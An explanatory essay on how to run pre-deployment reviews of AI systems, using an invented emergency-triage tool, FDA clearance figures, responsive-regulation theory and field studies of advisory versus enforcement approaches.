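# Coaching or gatekeeping: how to review AI systems before deployment

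## What a deployment review is, and two ways to run one

A deployment review is an examination of an AI system to decide whether and how people may use it. Developers review systems before releasing them, buyers review them before using them, and governments review some kinds of product. The applicant is the organisation that submits the system, and the reviewer is whoever examines it and makes the decision.

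Reviewers can run a deployment review in two ways. In a pass-fail review, the reviewer approves or refuses the system and gives the applicant no help in reaching approval. In supportive remediation, or coaching, the reviewer explains the faults, helps the applicant fix them and tests the system again before deciding. A bare refusal may leave the applicant unsure what was wrong, but a reviewer who helps may end up teaching the applicant how to pass the test.

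### One review, step by step

In an invented example, a hospital wants to buy a tool that reads the nurse's notes and vital signs for each patient arriving in the emergency department and rates how urgently the patient needs care. The vendor is the applicant, and the hospital's AI committee is the reviewer.

The vendor first submits the tool with a description of what it does, which patients it is for, and which version it is. Some submissions need more review than others. At UChicago Medicine, staff sort each one by risk before any evaluation begins (Dyrda, 2026, *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*). A tool that could leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room goes to full review. The committee should also decide at this stage which errors count. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a study conducted with lawyers on the legal uncertainties of medical AI, recommends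 that hospitals demand error measures tied to concrete harms before they buy a tool, and then write those measures into the contract. For triage, one such measure is the share of heart-attack patients whom the tool rates as non-urgent. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute because most people in an emergency department are not having a heart attack.

The committee then tests the tool, first on the hospital's own past records, even if the vendor has good results from elsewhere. George Siontis, a cardiologist at the University of Bern, and colleagues examined the public evidence on all 903 AI medical devices then listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They warned that a device validated in one country might do worse on another country's patients, as reported by RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals. Next, the committee can run the tool on current patients while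 nobody acts on its output. Duke Health's algorithm review includes such a stage, called "silent evaluation", according to the systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. A silent run cannot show what nurses will do with the ratings, so *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* argues for validating the whole pathway, including how clinicians respond and what happens to patients.

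Suppose the tool rates 1 in 50 heart-attack patients as non-urgent, a rate the committee accepts. Among those who spoke through an interpreter, the rate is 1 in 12. The committee writes this up as a finding, meaning a fault that the reviewer has recorded and reported to the applicant.

The decision that follows can have more than two outcomes. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI that changes after release, sorts each new version into approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. All four outcomes occurred when it was validated on an AI for sepsis. Drift between hospital sites led to a conditional approval, and a later version went to clinical review because its performance had dropped relative to a fixed reference.

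Monitoring continues after release, because the vendor will update the model and the hospital's forms and patients will change. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists version changes, new devices and shifts in population among the events that should trigger reassessment. The FDA lets a maker file a plan for some future modifications in advance, so that each one does not need a new submission. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) recommends that a body independent of both AI development and vendor relationships investigate if the tool fails.

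Researchers have recommended these steps far more often than they have tested them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, presents its own list (local validation, incident reporting, criteria for suspension and so on) as propositions and states that it is not a validated checklist.

### Where the two approaches part

The two kinds of review differ in what happens after the committee reaches its finding. In a pass-fail review, the vendor of the triage tool learns that the hospital has refused the tool, and perhaps which limit it broke. In supportive remediation, the committee shows the vendor some of the interpreter cases, and together they notice that the model does poorly on notes in the third person, such as "daughter says he feels pressure in his chest". The vendor retrains the model and the committee tests it again.

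The vendor can use the help to make a genuine fix, which removes the fault, or a cosmetic fix, which only gets the tool past the test that found it. Retraining on third-person notes might be a genuine fix. A rule that raises the urgency of any note containing the word "interpreter" would be cosmetic, because the tool would still fail the patient whose daughter translates. To tell the two apart, the committee needs a held-out test, made of cases that the vendor has not seen or had feedback on.

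A reviewer can also give conditional approval, which permits deployment within stated limits or requires fixes by a set date. The hospital might start using the tool now, exclude patients with interpreters, and give the vendor 90 days to fix it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends conditional approval for all consequential clinical AI. The approval should state the permitted purpose, the population and the accountable owner, and give someone outside the deploying team the right to call a new review.

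Hardly any real regime is purely one thing or the other. Even on paper it is difficult to keep a gate pure. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes about as strict a rule as one could ask for. An assessment gives each deployment five scores from 0 to 100, for risk (R), alignment with intended goals and norms (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). Then:

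Approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ; otherwise deny.

τ stands for the thresholds that a jurisdiction sets for that field of use. Excellent marks on four scores cannot make up for failing the fifth, and in safety-critical settings the lower end of each score's confidence interval has to clear its threshold. (Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so the rule as written would require a minimum level of risk. Presumably the scale runs the other way.) Yet the proposal also allows a third outcome, "approved with conditions", for instance with a mandatory human veto.

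The FDA and device makers go back and forth during the 510(k) process, the agency's main route for moderate-risk devices, although it also looks like a gate. The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the agency clears it or does not. The FDA accepted 3,867 of these applications for review in fiscal 2025. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the agency had cleared 3,234, refused 143 and deleted 157, and applicants had withdrawn 229. The average decision took 1.69 rounds of review. Of the 281 submissions that first failed the acceptance check, which comes before the review, 243 passed on a later attempt.

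Radiology is one of the fields where AI devices are most common, and the FDA's radiology office cleared 456 applications and refused 5. Its decisions took an average of 1.82 rounds, with about 78 days with the agency and 72 with the applicant. These figures cover all devices, with or without AI. An applicant that spends 72 days answering the reviewer's questions and is then cleared has received something close to coaching. The figures don't separate rounds that fixed a device from rounds that completed its paperwork. Refusal is much more common for novel devices, which have no comparable product on the market. Of 72 such requests from fiscal 2024, the FDA granted 29 and declined 18, and the other 25 were withdrawn or deleted.

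Regulators also mix the approaches over time, opening with persuasion and holding penalties in reserve, an arrangement that scholars call an enforcement pyramid.

### Who runs reviews in 2026

Developers review their own systems. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a scheme for reviewing Hyperscribe, an AI agent that works inside electronic health records. Under this scheme, Hyperscribe's developers test every candidate version against a full benchmark before deployment.

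Buyers and user organisations run reviews like the one in the invented hospital. Duke has a staged process for reusable AI tasks that search and summarise patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that two of the 752 tasks in use had completed approval for the whole health system. Individuals or small groups used the others, under lighter requirements. Nobody had independently validated the thresholds for moving a task to the next stage.

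One sector regulator, the FDA, has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), though apparently none built on generative AI as of June 2026. National testing is newer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that a 2026 US executive order has security agencies assess the cyber capabilities of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, against a classified standard that the director of the National Security Agency both sets and applies.

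### Four effects on what ends up in use

The most obvious effect of a review is screening, where the reviewer refuses a bad system and nobody uses it. A review can also lead to improvement, when the applicant repairs the system because of the findings, and to preparation before the applicant submits anything. A vendor that expects a hard test on heart-attack patients will probably run that test itself first. Coaching could weaken preparation if vendors learn that they can submit rough work and let the committee find the faults.

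Displacement, which happens when a refused applicant deploys anyway by a route with less review, works against all of these. For example, the Congressional Research Service explains that US law puts some decision-support software outside the FDA's reach if it meets criteria such as letting a health professional independently check the basis for its recommendations. The vendor of a refused triage device could try to rework it until it meets those criteria. The FDA declined to open another route in April 2026, when it rejected a request from the company Harrison.ai (Serebrov, 2026, *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices*). Harrison.ai had asked it to exempt certain diagnostic AI devices from premarket review if the maker already had clearance for a similar device and a robust monitoring plan.

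In a December 2025 survey of 518 health care providers and administrators, 17% admitted to using AI tools that their organisation had not approved, according to EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows*. Wolters Kluwer (2026), the company behind the survey, puts this down partly to a lack of approved options, but it sells clinical software to hospitals and so has an interest in that explanation. The survey is evidence only that hospital staff can bypass approval, and it does not establish that anyone had refused to approve these tools.

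A hypothetical example shows how the effects trade off. Suppose 30 triage tools with a serious fault come up for review, and the reviewer catches 20 of them. The other 10 get through under either approach. In a pass-fail review, the reviewer refuses the 20, but suppose 5 reach patients anyway, at hospitals that do not check. That leaves 15 faulty tools in use. With supportive remediation, suppose 16 of the 20 pass a retest, 14 through genuine fixes and 2 through cosmetic ones. The reviewer refuses the other 4, but 1 of those is used elsewhere. That leaves 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 faulty tools in use, so supportive remediation is safer in this case. But if 6 of the 16 fixes had been cosmetic, the total would have been 17, and pass-fail review would have been safer.

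More generally, let d be the share of refused faulty systems that go into use anyway, and c the share of passed retests in which the fix was only cosmetic. Coaching leaves fewer faulty systems in use when c is smaller than d. Without coaching, the committee would have refused each system that now passes the retest, and the system would have gone into use with its fault with probability d. With coaching, that probability is c. This model is crude because it ignores preparation and assumes that a committee that spends a month helping one vendor still catches as many faults in the next vendor's tool.

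### Approved, compliant and safe

Even a count of faulty systems is only a proxy for harm to people, which is what matters. One faulty tool used in forty hospitals can do more harm than ten faulty tools each used in one small clinic. "Safer" therefore has to mean fewer or less severe harms once systems are in use.

Approval rates do not measure harm. The FDA cleared about 96% of the fiscal 2025 510(k) applications it had decided. The rate could be that high because the agency's questions led applicants to fix their devices, or because the standard was low. Compliance with stated requirements does not measure harm either. Saparning points out that an organisation can satisfy ISO standards, which concern its procedures, and still deploy a system that is biased or unsafe where it is used. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while it deteriorates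 in one hospital or one group of patients. For the triage tool, the right measure would be the number of patients harmed because the tool rated them too low, including patients at any hospital that adopted it after a refusal.

### Why volunteers mislead

If vendors choose whether to be coached, a lower count of harms among coached vendors is only weak evidence that coaching works. Careful vendors may be more likely to sign up, a problem statisticians call selection bias. For example, suppose that 10% of 100 careful vendors and 40% of 100 careless ones have a serious fault in their tool, and that 80 of the careful vendors and 20 of the careless ones sign up. Even if the coaching has no effect, 16 of the 100 coached vendors will have faulty tools, compared with 34 of the 100 others, so coaching will appear to have cut faults by about half.

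The FDA runs a program with the same problem. Before applying, a company can send in a "Pre-Submission", a formal request for the agency's written feedback. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* counts 4,198 of them for fiscal 2025. Companies choose whether to ask, so if mostly careful ones do, the feedback will look more useful than it is. But a company may also ask because its device is novel and it expects trouble, which can make the feedback look useless or even harmful.

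Comparisons that look only at cleared devices also leave out dropouts, such as the 386 fiscal 2025 510(k) applications that applicants withdrew or the FDA deleted. A fairer test would start with vendors who all want coaching, give it to a randomly chosen half, and count the harms from every tool that entered, including those whose makers abandoned the review and sold them elsewhere.

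## Deciding how to begin: persuasion first, penalties in reserve

Once the hospital's AI committee knows that the triage tool fails patients who speak through an interpreter, it has to decide whether to begin by explaining the problem to the vendor and offering help, or by making a threat. Inspectors of mines, factories and nursing homes faced the same choice long before AI, and much of the advice to them comes from a theory called responsive regulation. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) told regulators to start with persuasion, move to penalties if the firm does not respond, and ease off once it does. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes this as arguably the most influential model of enforcement in recent years.

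### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres, a legal scholar, and Braithwaite, who studies corporate crime, drew a regulator's possible responses as a pyramid. In their example, an inspector first tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. If the firm still does not comply, the agency suspends its licence and finally revokes it. The pyramid narrows because each step should be rarer than the one below. When the firm reforms, the agency returns to milder steps.

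The steps differ from field to field. A hospital cannot prosecute anyone, but it could first explain the finding, then put it in writing with a deadline, stop using the tool for patients with interpreters, suspend it altogether, and finally end the contract and exclude the vendor from the next tender. Ayres and Braithwaite also drew a pyramid for whole industries, which starts with self-regulation. If an industry abuses that freedom, the government makes firms write their own rules and stands ready to enforce them. The next step is for the government to write the rules itself.

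They had several reasons for starting with persuasion. Punishment is expensive, and a mine inspector who prosecutes every violation spends more time in court than in mines. Threats also put off people who would have cooperated. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, nursing homes often made costly improvements even where regulators never took anyone to court, because managers agreed with the inspector or simply because it was the law. Friendly inspectors also learned more. Safety managers at coal mines told them privately that head office thought a hazard too expensive to fix, and pointed them to the files that proved it.

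This last reason probably applies best to AI, because a vendor knows far more about its model than a hospital can learn by testing it. However, the fieldwork consisted of interviews and observation, so it shows that such managers exist but not how common they are.

Regulators who rely only on persuasion invite abuse. Chester Bowles, who helped run US price controls during the Second World War, reckoned that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey only if the government looked able to punish the 5%. This was an administrator's impression, but it explains why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a credible penalty at the top of their enforcement pyramid.

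A regulator also needs penalties between persuasion and its harshest sanction. If an agency's only penalty is taking a television station off the air, broadcasters know that it won't do so over an ordinary breach. Intermediate penalties also discourage stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which firms often save money by bargaining over a fix instead of making it at once. Bargaining no longer saves them money if the penalty grows while they do it. If the hospital already uses the triage tool, a vendor could delay the fix by repeatedly asking for clarification and be paid for the faulty version for a year.

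Ayres and Braithwaite suspected that the harsher the final penalty, the more cases would end in persuasion. A study of 96 Australian regulators had found a group that almost never used their enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or halting an oil rig. The study could not measure whether these "benign big guns" achieved more than other agencies, and an agency that never uses its powers might just be timid. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later set limits on the idea, although its evidence concerns armed struggle against governments, which is very different from withdrawing a product's licence.

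For AI, regulators may find it hard to use the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that even a good governance system only reduces risk, so regulators struggle to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. They could more easily defend a penalty for ignoring a finding than one for the original fault.

### A game between regulator and firm

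Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, argued that even if firms care only about money, a regulator should start softly, as long as it is ready to retaliate. In his example, loosely based on two pollution cases in California, each year the firm complies or evades, and the agency either is flexible about how the firm cuts its emissions or enforces the rules to the letter.

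| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons less pollution; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons less; firm pays $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons less; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons less; firm pays $3 million |

Strictness towards a firm that complies produces the largest cut, because the firm redesigns its production and then also has to install the legally required equipment. If the agency and the firm meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict. They therefore end up with a 75-ton cut that costs the firm $3 million, although both would prefer a 100-ton cut that costs it $2 million.

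The calculation changes if the firm and the agency expect to meet again. Scholz's agency plays tit for tat. It starts out flexible, is strict with any firm that evaded in the last round, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. Let w be what a dollar in the next round is worth to the firm today. A firm that evades once and then complies saves $1 million now but pays $4 million instead of $2 million in the next round, a loss worth 2w million dollars today. Evading once therefore pays only if w is below 0.5. A firm that evades for good saves $1 million once and then pays an extra $1 million in every later round. Those extra payments are worth w/(1 − w) million dollars today, which is more than the saving if w is above 0.5.

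In general, compliance is the firm's best choice in every round if

w > max[(t − r)/(r − s), (p − s)/(t − p)]

Here the firm's payoffs from evading and complying are t and r when the agency is flexible, and p and s when it is strict. The second fraction covers a firm that has already evaded and is deciding whether to comply again. In the example both fractions equal 0.5. Scholz put w at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, based on its cost of capital, so such a company would do better by complying.

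Each update to the triage tool could be a round. The vendor has a reason to fix the interpreter problem properly because the committee will also review the next version, and can make that review quick or painful.

The result depends on demanding assumptions, one of which is that the firm expects further dealings. If it saw only a 60% chance of another round, its w would fall from 0.8 to 0.48 and evading would become its better option. A start-up about to run out of money, or one that expects to sell to the hospital only once, has little to fear from next year's review.

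The agency also has to see what the firm did. Scholz treats slow detection as a longer round, so w falls to 0.64 if cheating takes two years to detect. By the same arithmetic, w would fall to 0.41 after four years, which is below the threshold. If an AI review has no held-out test, the vendor could pass off a cosmetic fix as a real one in every round and still get the friendly treatment.

The agency must also be willing to punish. In the table, strictness is always worth 25 tons to it, but conflict has drawbacks for real agencies. If leniency brought political support worth more than 25 tons, Scholz's agency would always be lenient and the firm would evade every year. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) includes such a drawback in a game about AI, where punishing an unsafe developer lowers the regulator's payoff but catching one earns it a reward.

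How much the agency asks for also matters. In another of Scholz's examples, the threshold for w is 0.67. Raising the cost of cooperating by $150, from $9,400 to $9,550, lifts the threshold to 0.92, and a firm with a w of 0.8 would stop cooperating. Letting cooperative firms save 10% by meeting the goal in their own way lowers the threshold to 0.23. This supports telling the vendor what has to improve and letting it decide how.

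Scholz's agency looks only at the last round. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance, instead describes penalties that grow with a player's record of defections and can fade over time. Under such a scheme, a vendor caught making its third cosmetic fix in a row would face a larger penalty than one caught for the first time.

### Applicants who do not know how, do not want to, or cannot

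The game assumes that every firm could comply if it wanted to, but firms can break rules for different reasons. The OECD, for example, distinguishes between failure to understand the law, loss of belief in it, the cost of complying and weak enforcement.

If a vendor never noticed that interpreter notes are often in the third person, it does not know how to comply and needs an explanation, perhaps with some sample cases. A vendor that knows about the fault but expects few hospitals to check does not want to comply, and more explanation will not help. A vendor that built its tool on another company's model and cannot retrain it may be unable to comply even if it wants to.

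Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, assigns each kind of firm a level of the pyramid. He recommends dialogue for well-meaning firms, penalties for calculating ones, and "incapacitation" (taking away the power to do harm) for incompetent or irrational ones. If a nuclear plant's manager lacks the engineering knowledge for the job, a larger fine will not supply it, so someone else has to take over. If the whole management is incompetent, the company should lose its licence. For the vendor that cannot retrain its model, incapacitation means that the hospital refuses the tool or restricts its use. The same would hold if nobody yet knew how to remove the fault, which is a real possibility with AI.

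Braithwaite has the regulator start with dialogue and learn from the response, rather than sort firms in advance. Ayres and Braithwaite also favored this approach because the same executive can be conscientious in one meeting and calculating in the next, and friendly treatment tends to bring out the better side. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, object that this can waste effort. They argue that the regulator should start with tougher measures if research shows that most of the firms causing a problem ignore advice. The objection seems strongest where the reviewer already has a record of the vendor's conduct. For example, a vendor that has passed off a cosmetic fix as genuine no longer has a claim to a soft start.

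Braithwaite later added a pyramid of supports, which builds on what a firm does well, to the pyramid of sanctions, which deals with what it does badly. In *responsive regulation*, an overview of the theory, Braithwaite explains that leading firms can raise an industry's standards and then bring lagging firms up to them. The hospital might ask a vendor that handles interpreter notes well to show its method to other hospitals, or offer it more test data for other languages.

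Supports can be hard to distinguish from rewards. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, warned that firms are more likely to game a regulator's rewards than a market's, because they face competition in most markets but seldom have a choice of regulator. If the hospital promised a lighter review to vendors with no reported incidents, for instance, some vendors would probably report fewer incidents.

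### When a soft start goes wrong

The theory is easiest to apply when one regulator deals with one firm. Baldwin and Black drew on 50 interviews with staff at Defra, the UK's environment department, and found that several bodies often enforced the same rules. Three of them shared enforcement of cattle identification. A firm that hears something different from each body may not realise that any of them is escalating. The triage vendor could be in a similar position if the FDA had cleared its tool and the hospital was threatening to drop it.

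Weak detection is another problem. UK fisheries inspectors checked so few boats and landings that nobody could tell how many infringements they missed. An agency in that position cannot know which firms deserve a tougher response. Other agencies lack the money or political backing to escalate, or have fines so small that offenders can ignore them. Baldwin and Black would extend the theory by having regulators respond to a firm's culture, to their own institutional constraints and to evidence about whether their methods work, as well as to how cooperative the firm is. They admit that this is difficult.

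In 2006 Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar who had studied how Australia enforced its law against cartels, described a related problem as the "compliance trap". If politicians and business leaders do not see an offence as a serious moral wrong, a regulator that treats it as one provokes a backlash, while a lenient regulator does little to change anyone's mind. Braithwaite answers such worries by arguing that firms see a penalty as fairer if the regulator has tried dialogue first. That may win over a firm that resents being punished, but it helps less when the people with power over the regulator do not believe in the rule.

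In a 1987 study of an asbestos mine in New South Wales, Neil Gunningham found that persuasion had given way to what he called "negotiated non-compliance", in which inspectors kept up good relations with the company and hardly enforced the law at all. Ayres and Braithwaite could fairly reply that those inspectors never moved up the pyramid, but an agency that dislikes conflict can always say that it is still on the first step. That would be harder to say if the agency had announced a date for moving to the next step. Ayres and Braithwaite's own safeguard is to give outside groups, such as unions, a place in the process.

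Baldwin and Black also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that basing the response on how cooperative a firm is can be unfair. A polite firm that causes widespread harm may get off more lightly than a rude one with a minor breach. Someone reviewing an AI system can avoid much of this unfairness by using the severity of the fault to decide whether anyone may use the system, and the vendor's conduct only to decide how much help to give the vendor.

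Escalation is least suited to a fault that could do all its damage at once. Baldwin and Black note that a regulator of catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid. Braithwaite partly disagrees. Even when the operator of a nuclear plant flouts its safety duties, he would try dialogue first unless he had compelling reasons not to.

The disagreement matters less before deployment, because a reviewer can withhold permission and be helpful at the same time. While the tool is switched off, the committee can take its time explaining the interpreter fault. This only delays the tool, though delay can be harmful too if the tool would have been better than what the hospital does now. Once the tool is in use, it may send someone with a heart attack to the waiting room while the committee is still trying to persuade the vendor. For a fault that serious, the committee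 should suspend the tool first and coach the vendor afterwards. Even withholding permission is not enough if a system can do harm before release, for example while its developer uses it internally.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market of AI providers and gives its regulator a way to skip steps. The regulator can request voluntary commitments, publish a warning, require disclosure, order an audit, impose a fine or launch an emergency investigation. In one version of the simulation, it has to wait 3 months between requests for commitments and 10 months between fines, but it can launch an emergency investigation at any time.

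### Carrying it out

Jeroen van der Heijden, who studies regulation, went through more than 1,000 articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book and found 30 that directly assessed how the approach performed. *Responsive regulation (4)*, van der Heijden's summary of the review, reports that the approach did better than the alternatives in 8 of 24 cases and worse in 6, while the results in the other 10 were unclear or depended on circumstances. The review is more useful on how to carry out the approach.

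Responsive regulation gives more discretion to the staff who deal with firms directly, and without training or written guidance they may apply it inconsistently or favour some firms. Firms that do not know the rules well tend to experience escalation as bullying, and many think the regulator is harsher than it means to be. Van der Heijden therefore suggests explaining the approach at the start of the relationship. For the hospital, that would mean telling the vendor at the first meeting what will happen if a fix fails, and by when.

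The right moment to escalate is harder to determine. A penalty at the start can sometimes help by showing that the regulator has power. Where the rule of law is weak, firms may take a friendly opening as a sign that they can manipulate the regulator. But harsh treatment can make sceptical firms more sceptical. These findings come from fields such as food safety and environmental protection, and an AI reviewer cannot apply them as a formula.

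The review also warns about firms that have all the required systems and procedures on paper but do not use them. With these firms, monitoring works better than the threat of a penalty. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) warns of the same thing at AI companies, which it calls "symbolic compliance". It also reports that companies often change their behaviour when they expect regulation, before anyone enforces it. A hospital could use this by publishing its tests and ladder of responses before vendors apply.

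Finally, a soft approach can collapse after an accident. If the public blames an agency's leniency, politicians may push it into a sudden crackdown, which can quickly destroy firms' trust in the agency. An AI committee would face the same pressure if a patient died while it was still coaching the vendor of a tool already in use.

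## What field studies found when regulators advised and when they enforced

Few researchers have compared advice with enforcement directly. Most of them measured whether firms obeyed a rule or checked themselves more often. Only a few counted injuries, even though a firm can comply with the rules and still be unsafe.

In *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, Carrigan and Harrington (2015) call the two styles accommodative and legalistic enforcement. Accommodative inspectors educate, negotiate and persuade, while legalistic inspectors apply the rules strictly and punish violations. Carrigan and Harrington see the two styles as ends of a continuum, and the agencies in these studies generally used some of both.

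### A randomised trial of letters to contractors

American contractors who renovate homes, childcare facilities or preschools built before 1978 must hold a lead-safety certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), because sanding or demolishing surfaces with old paint releases toxic dust. To apply, a contractor simply fills in an online form and attests that trained staff will handle any job with lead paint. Even so, only about 3% of the California contractors likely to need a certificate had one. The EPA inspected fewer than 0.5% of the country's renovators each year, so the maximum fine of $40,576 per violation deterred few of them.

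For *Sending a Message* (2026), Short, Toffel and colleagues worked with the EPA's regional office to test which kind of letter would get more contractors to apply. They randomly divided 25,000 licensed contractors without a valid certificate into five groups of 5,000. One group received nothing. Another received a letter on EPA stationery that explained the rule, how to comply and where to find help. The other three groups received the same letter, each with a different passage added. One version warned that the EPA gives priority to inspecting uncertified firms and that many of them end up paying penalties. Another said that Home Depot hires only certified contractors for this work. The last described what lead does to children and adults, and told contractors that the health of their community depended on them.

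The EPA posted nearly all the letters in January 2023, and the researchers counted new certificates four months later.

| Letter | All contractors | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Information and help | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Same, plus warning of inspection | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Same, plus moral appeal | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
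| Same, plus business opportunity | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

Information produced most of the gain. The plain letter led to 200 certificates, compared with 11 in the group that got no letter. Adding the warning raised the number to 238, so the warning accounts for about a sixth of the improvement. But the plain letter also mentioned possible penalties, though it didn't stress them. Any contractor who gets a letter from a regulator also learns that the regulator knows the firm exists. To separate the effect of information from the effect of fear, the researchers would have needed a letter that didn't mention penalties.

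The warning made a clear difference only to contractors who had never held a certificate, 127 of whom applied after the warning and 85 after the plain letter. Short and colleagues suggest that these firms may have thought they were invisible to the EPA. Contractors whose certificates had lapsed perhaps knew that inspections were rare, or just needed a reminder. But only about 1,150 firms with lapsed certificates received each letter, so the study could have missed a real effect of around two percentage points in either direction. Overall, 238 certificates followed the warning and 200 followed the plain letter, but a simple two-sample test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.06, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

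Lapsed contractors in the trial, who had complied before, applied at about the same rate with or without the warning. This gives little support to the argument, often made by critics of tough enforcement, that threats offend people who were willing to comply. The moral appeal does seem to have put these contractors off. Short and colleagues wonder whether some felt accused of poisoning children when they had only let a certificate expire. The business pitch did even worse, perhaps because it looked like an advertisement.

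The trial is only weak evidence against Ayres and Braithwaite, who expected moral persuasion to work best with penalties kept in the background. They had in mind an inspector talking to a manager over months or years, not a paragraph in a form letter. The trial is better evidence on how to write to strangers. A regulator should explain the rule and how to comply, mention that it checks, and leave out attempts to persuade.

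Even after the most successful letter, more than 95% of recipients remained uncertified. Some of them probably did no work that the rule covers. But even if half of the lapsed contractors had stopped doing such work, fewer than 14% of those still doing it would have renewed. The warning may also lose its effect once contractors notice that no inspector comes.

The trial's biggest limitation is that it counted certificates and did not measure lead dust in houses. A contractor could fill in the form and then go on sanding as before. In AI review terms, the researchers could not tell genuine fixes from cosmetic ones.

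### Injuries after inspections and consultations

Washington State has better data on harm. Its safety division inspects workplaces and can issue citations, which may carry fines. It also offers consultations to firms that want advice. Since 2002, state researchers have compared injury claims after each kind of visit. They count fairly serious cases, such as injuries that keep someone off work for at least four days, disable them permanently or kill them, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *DOSH Inspection Effectiveness* (2025).

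*DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025) reports the average change in the claims rate from the year of a visit to the year after, across five annual studies. The figures are adjusted for each firm's size and earlier claims. Fixed sites are places such as factories, schools and farms. In mobile industries, such as construction and trucking, the workplace keeps changing.

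| | Fixed sites, all injuries | Fixed sites, without musculoskeletal | Mobile, all injuries | Mobile, without musculoskeletal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visit | −1.2% | +1.0% | −3.1% | −0.1% |
| Inspection | −21.8% | −20.8% | −6.8% | −15.8% |
| Inspection with citation | −24.7% | −26.5% | −8.3% | −18.0% |
| Inspection without citation | −15.5% | −10.4% | −4.6% | −12.8% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | −10.7% | +13.8% | +7.8% |

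At fixed sites, advice looks as effective as enforcement. Claims fell by about 20 percentage points more at firms that had either an advisory consultation or an enforcement inspection than at firms that had neither. In mobile industries, claims fell a little after inspections but rose by 13.8% after consultations.

The consultation figures rest on very few firms, so they do not show that advice leads to more injuries among builders. In the latest year, 427 of the firms in the study had an inspection and 101 had a consultation, and only 42 of the consultations were in mobile industries. Claims in mobile industries fell by 3.0% after consultations that year, which shows how much the result varies. Averaged over all 21 annual studies, claims changed by +1.0% in mobile industries and −12.6% at fixed sites after consultations, and by −9.4% and −15.2% after inspections. Inspections still did better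 over this longer period, but by a smaller margin.

A bigger problem is that selection bias could distort the figures because, according to Foley, firms usually ask for consultations themselves. If a manager asks for advice after a terrible year, injuries would probably return to their usual level whether or not the advice was any good. Foley also notes that the adviser does not always visit, and that the advice may cover the whole safety program or a single narrow issue.

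Inspections have this problem too. About two-thirds of the inspected firms in the latest study had unscheduled visits, and most such visits follow a complaint, a referral or an injury that put someone in hospital. Foley adjusts for claims in the two years before the year of the visit, but this does not remove a spike in that year itself. At fixed sites, claims fell by 22.7% after scheduled inspections and by 20.6% after unscheduled ones, so a return to normal after a bad year is unlikely to explain the whole drop. This comparison is only a partial check, because the division also uses firms' claims histories to draw up its schedule. In mobile industries, claims rose by 2.5% after scheduled inspections.

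The larger drop after citations suggests that penalties help, but the cited firms also had more to fix, because inspectors issue citations where they find violations. *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims* (Foley, Fan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier analysis that pooled ten years of visits, found a smaller effect. Claims for lost work time fell by 4% at inspected firms relative to uninspected ones. Citations were associated with a 20% relative fall in claims for non-musculoskeletal injuries, while for consultations the paper reported only that similar results "may" exist. The annual studies also exclude very small firms and firms with several locations, so the state can evaluate only about 15% of its visits, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Effectiveness of Compliance Activities*.

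The breakdown by type of injury is probably the most interesting result for AI. Washington has no specific rule on the hazards that cause musculoskeletal disorders. When those injuries are excluded, the drop after inspections in mobile industries more than doubles, from 6.8% to 15.8%, while the drop after consultations at fixed sites halves, from 21.3% to 10.7%. Possibly inspectors get firms to fix what the rules cover, while advisers can also deal with hazards the rules don't cover. There were few consultations, so this is only a suggestion. If it is right, a pass-fail review of the triage tool would improve the error rates that the hospital had written down, and an adviser might also notice that nurses override the ratings on night shifts.

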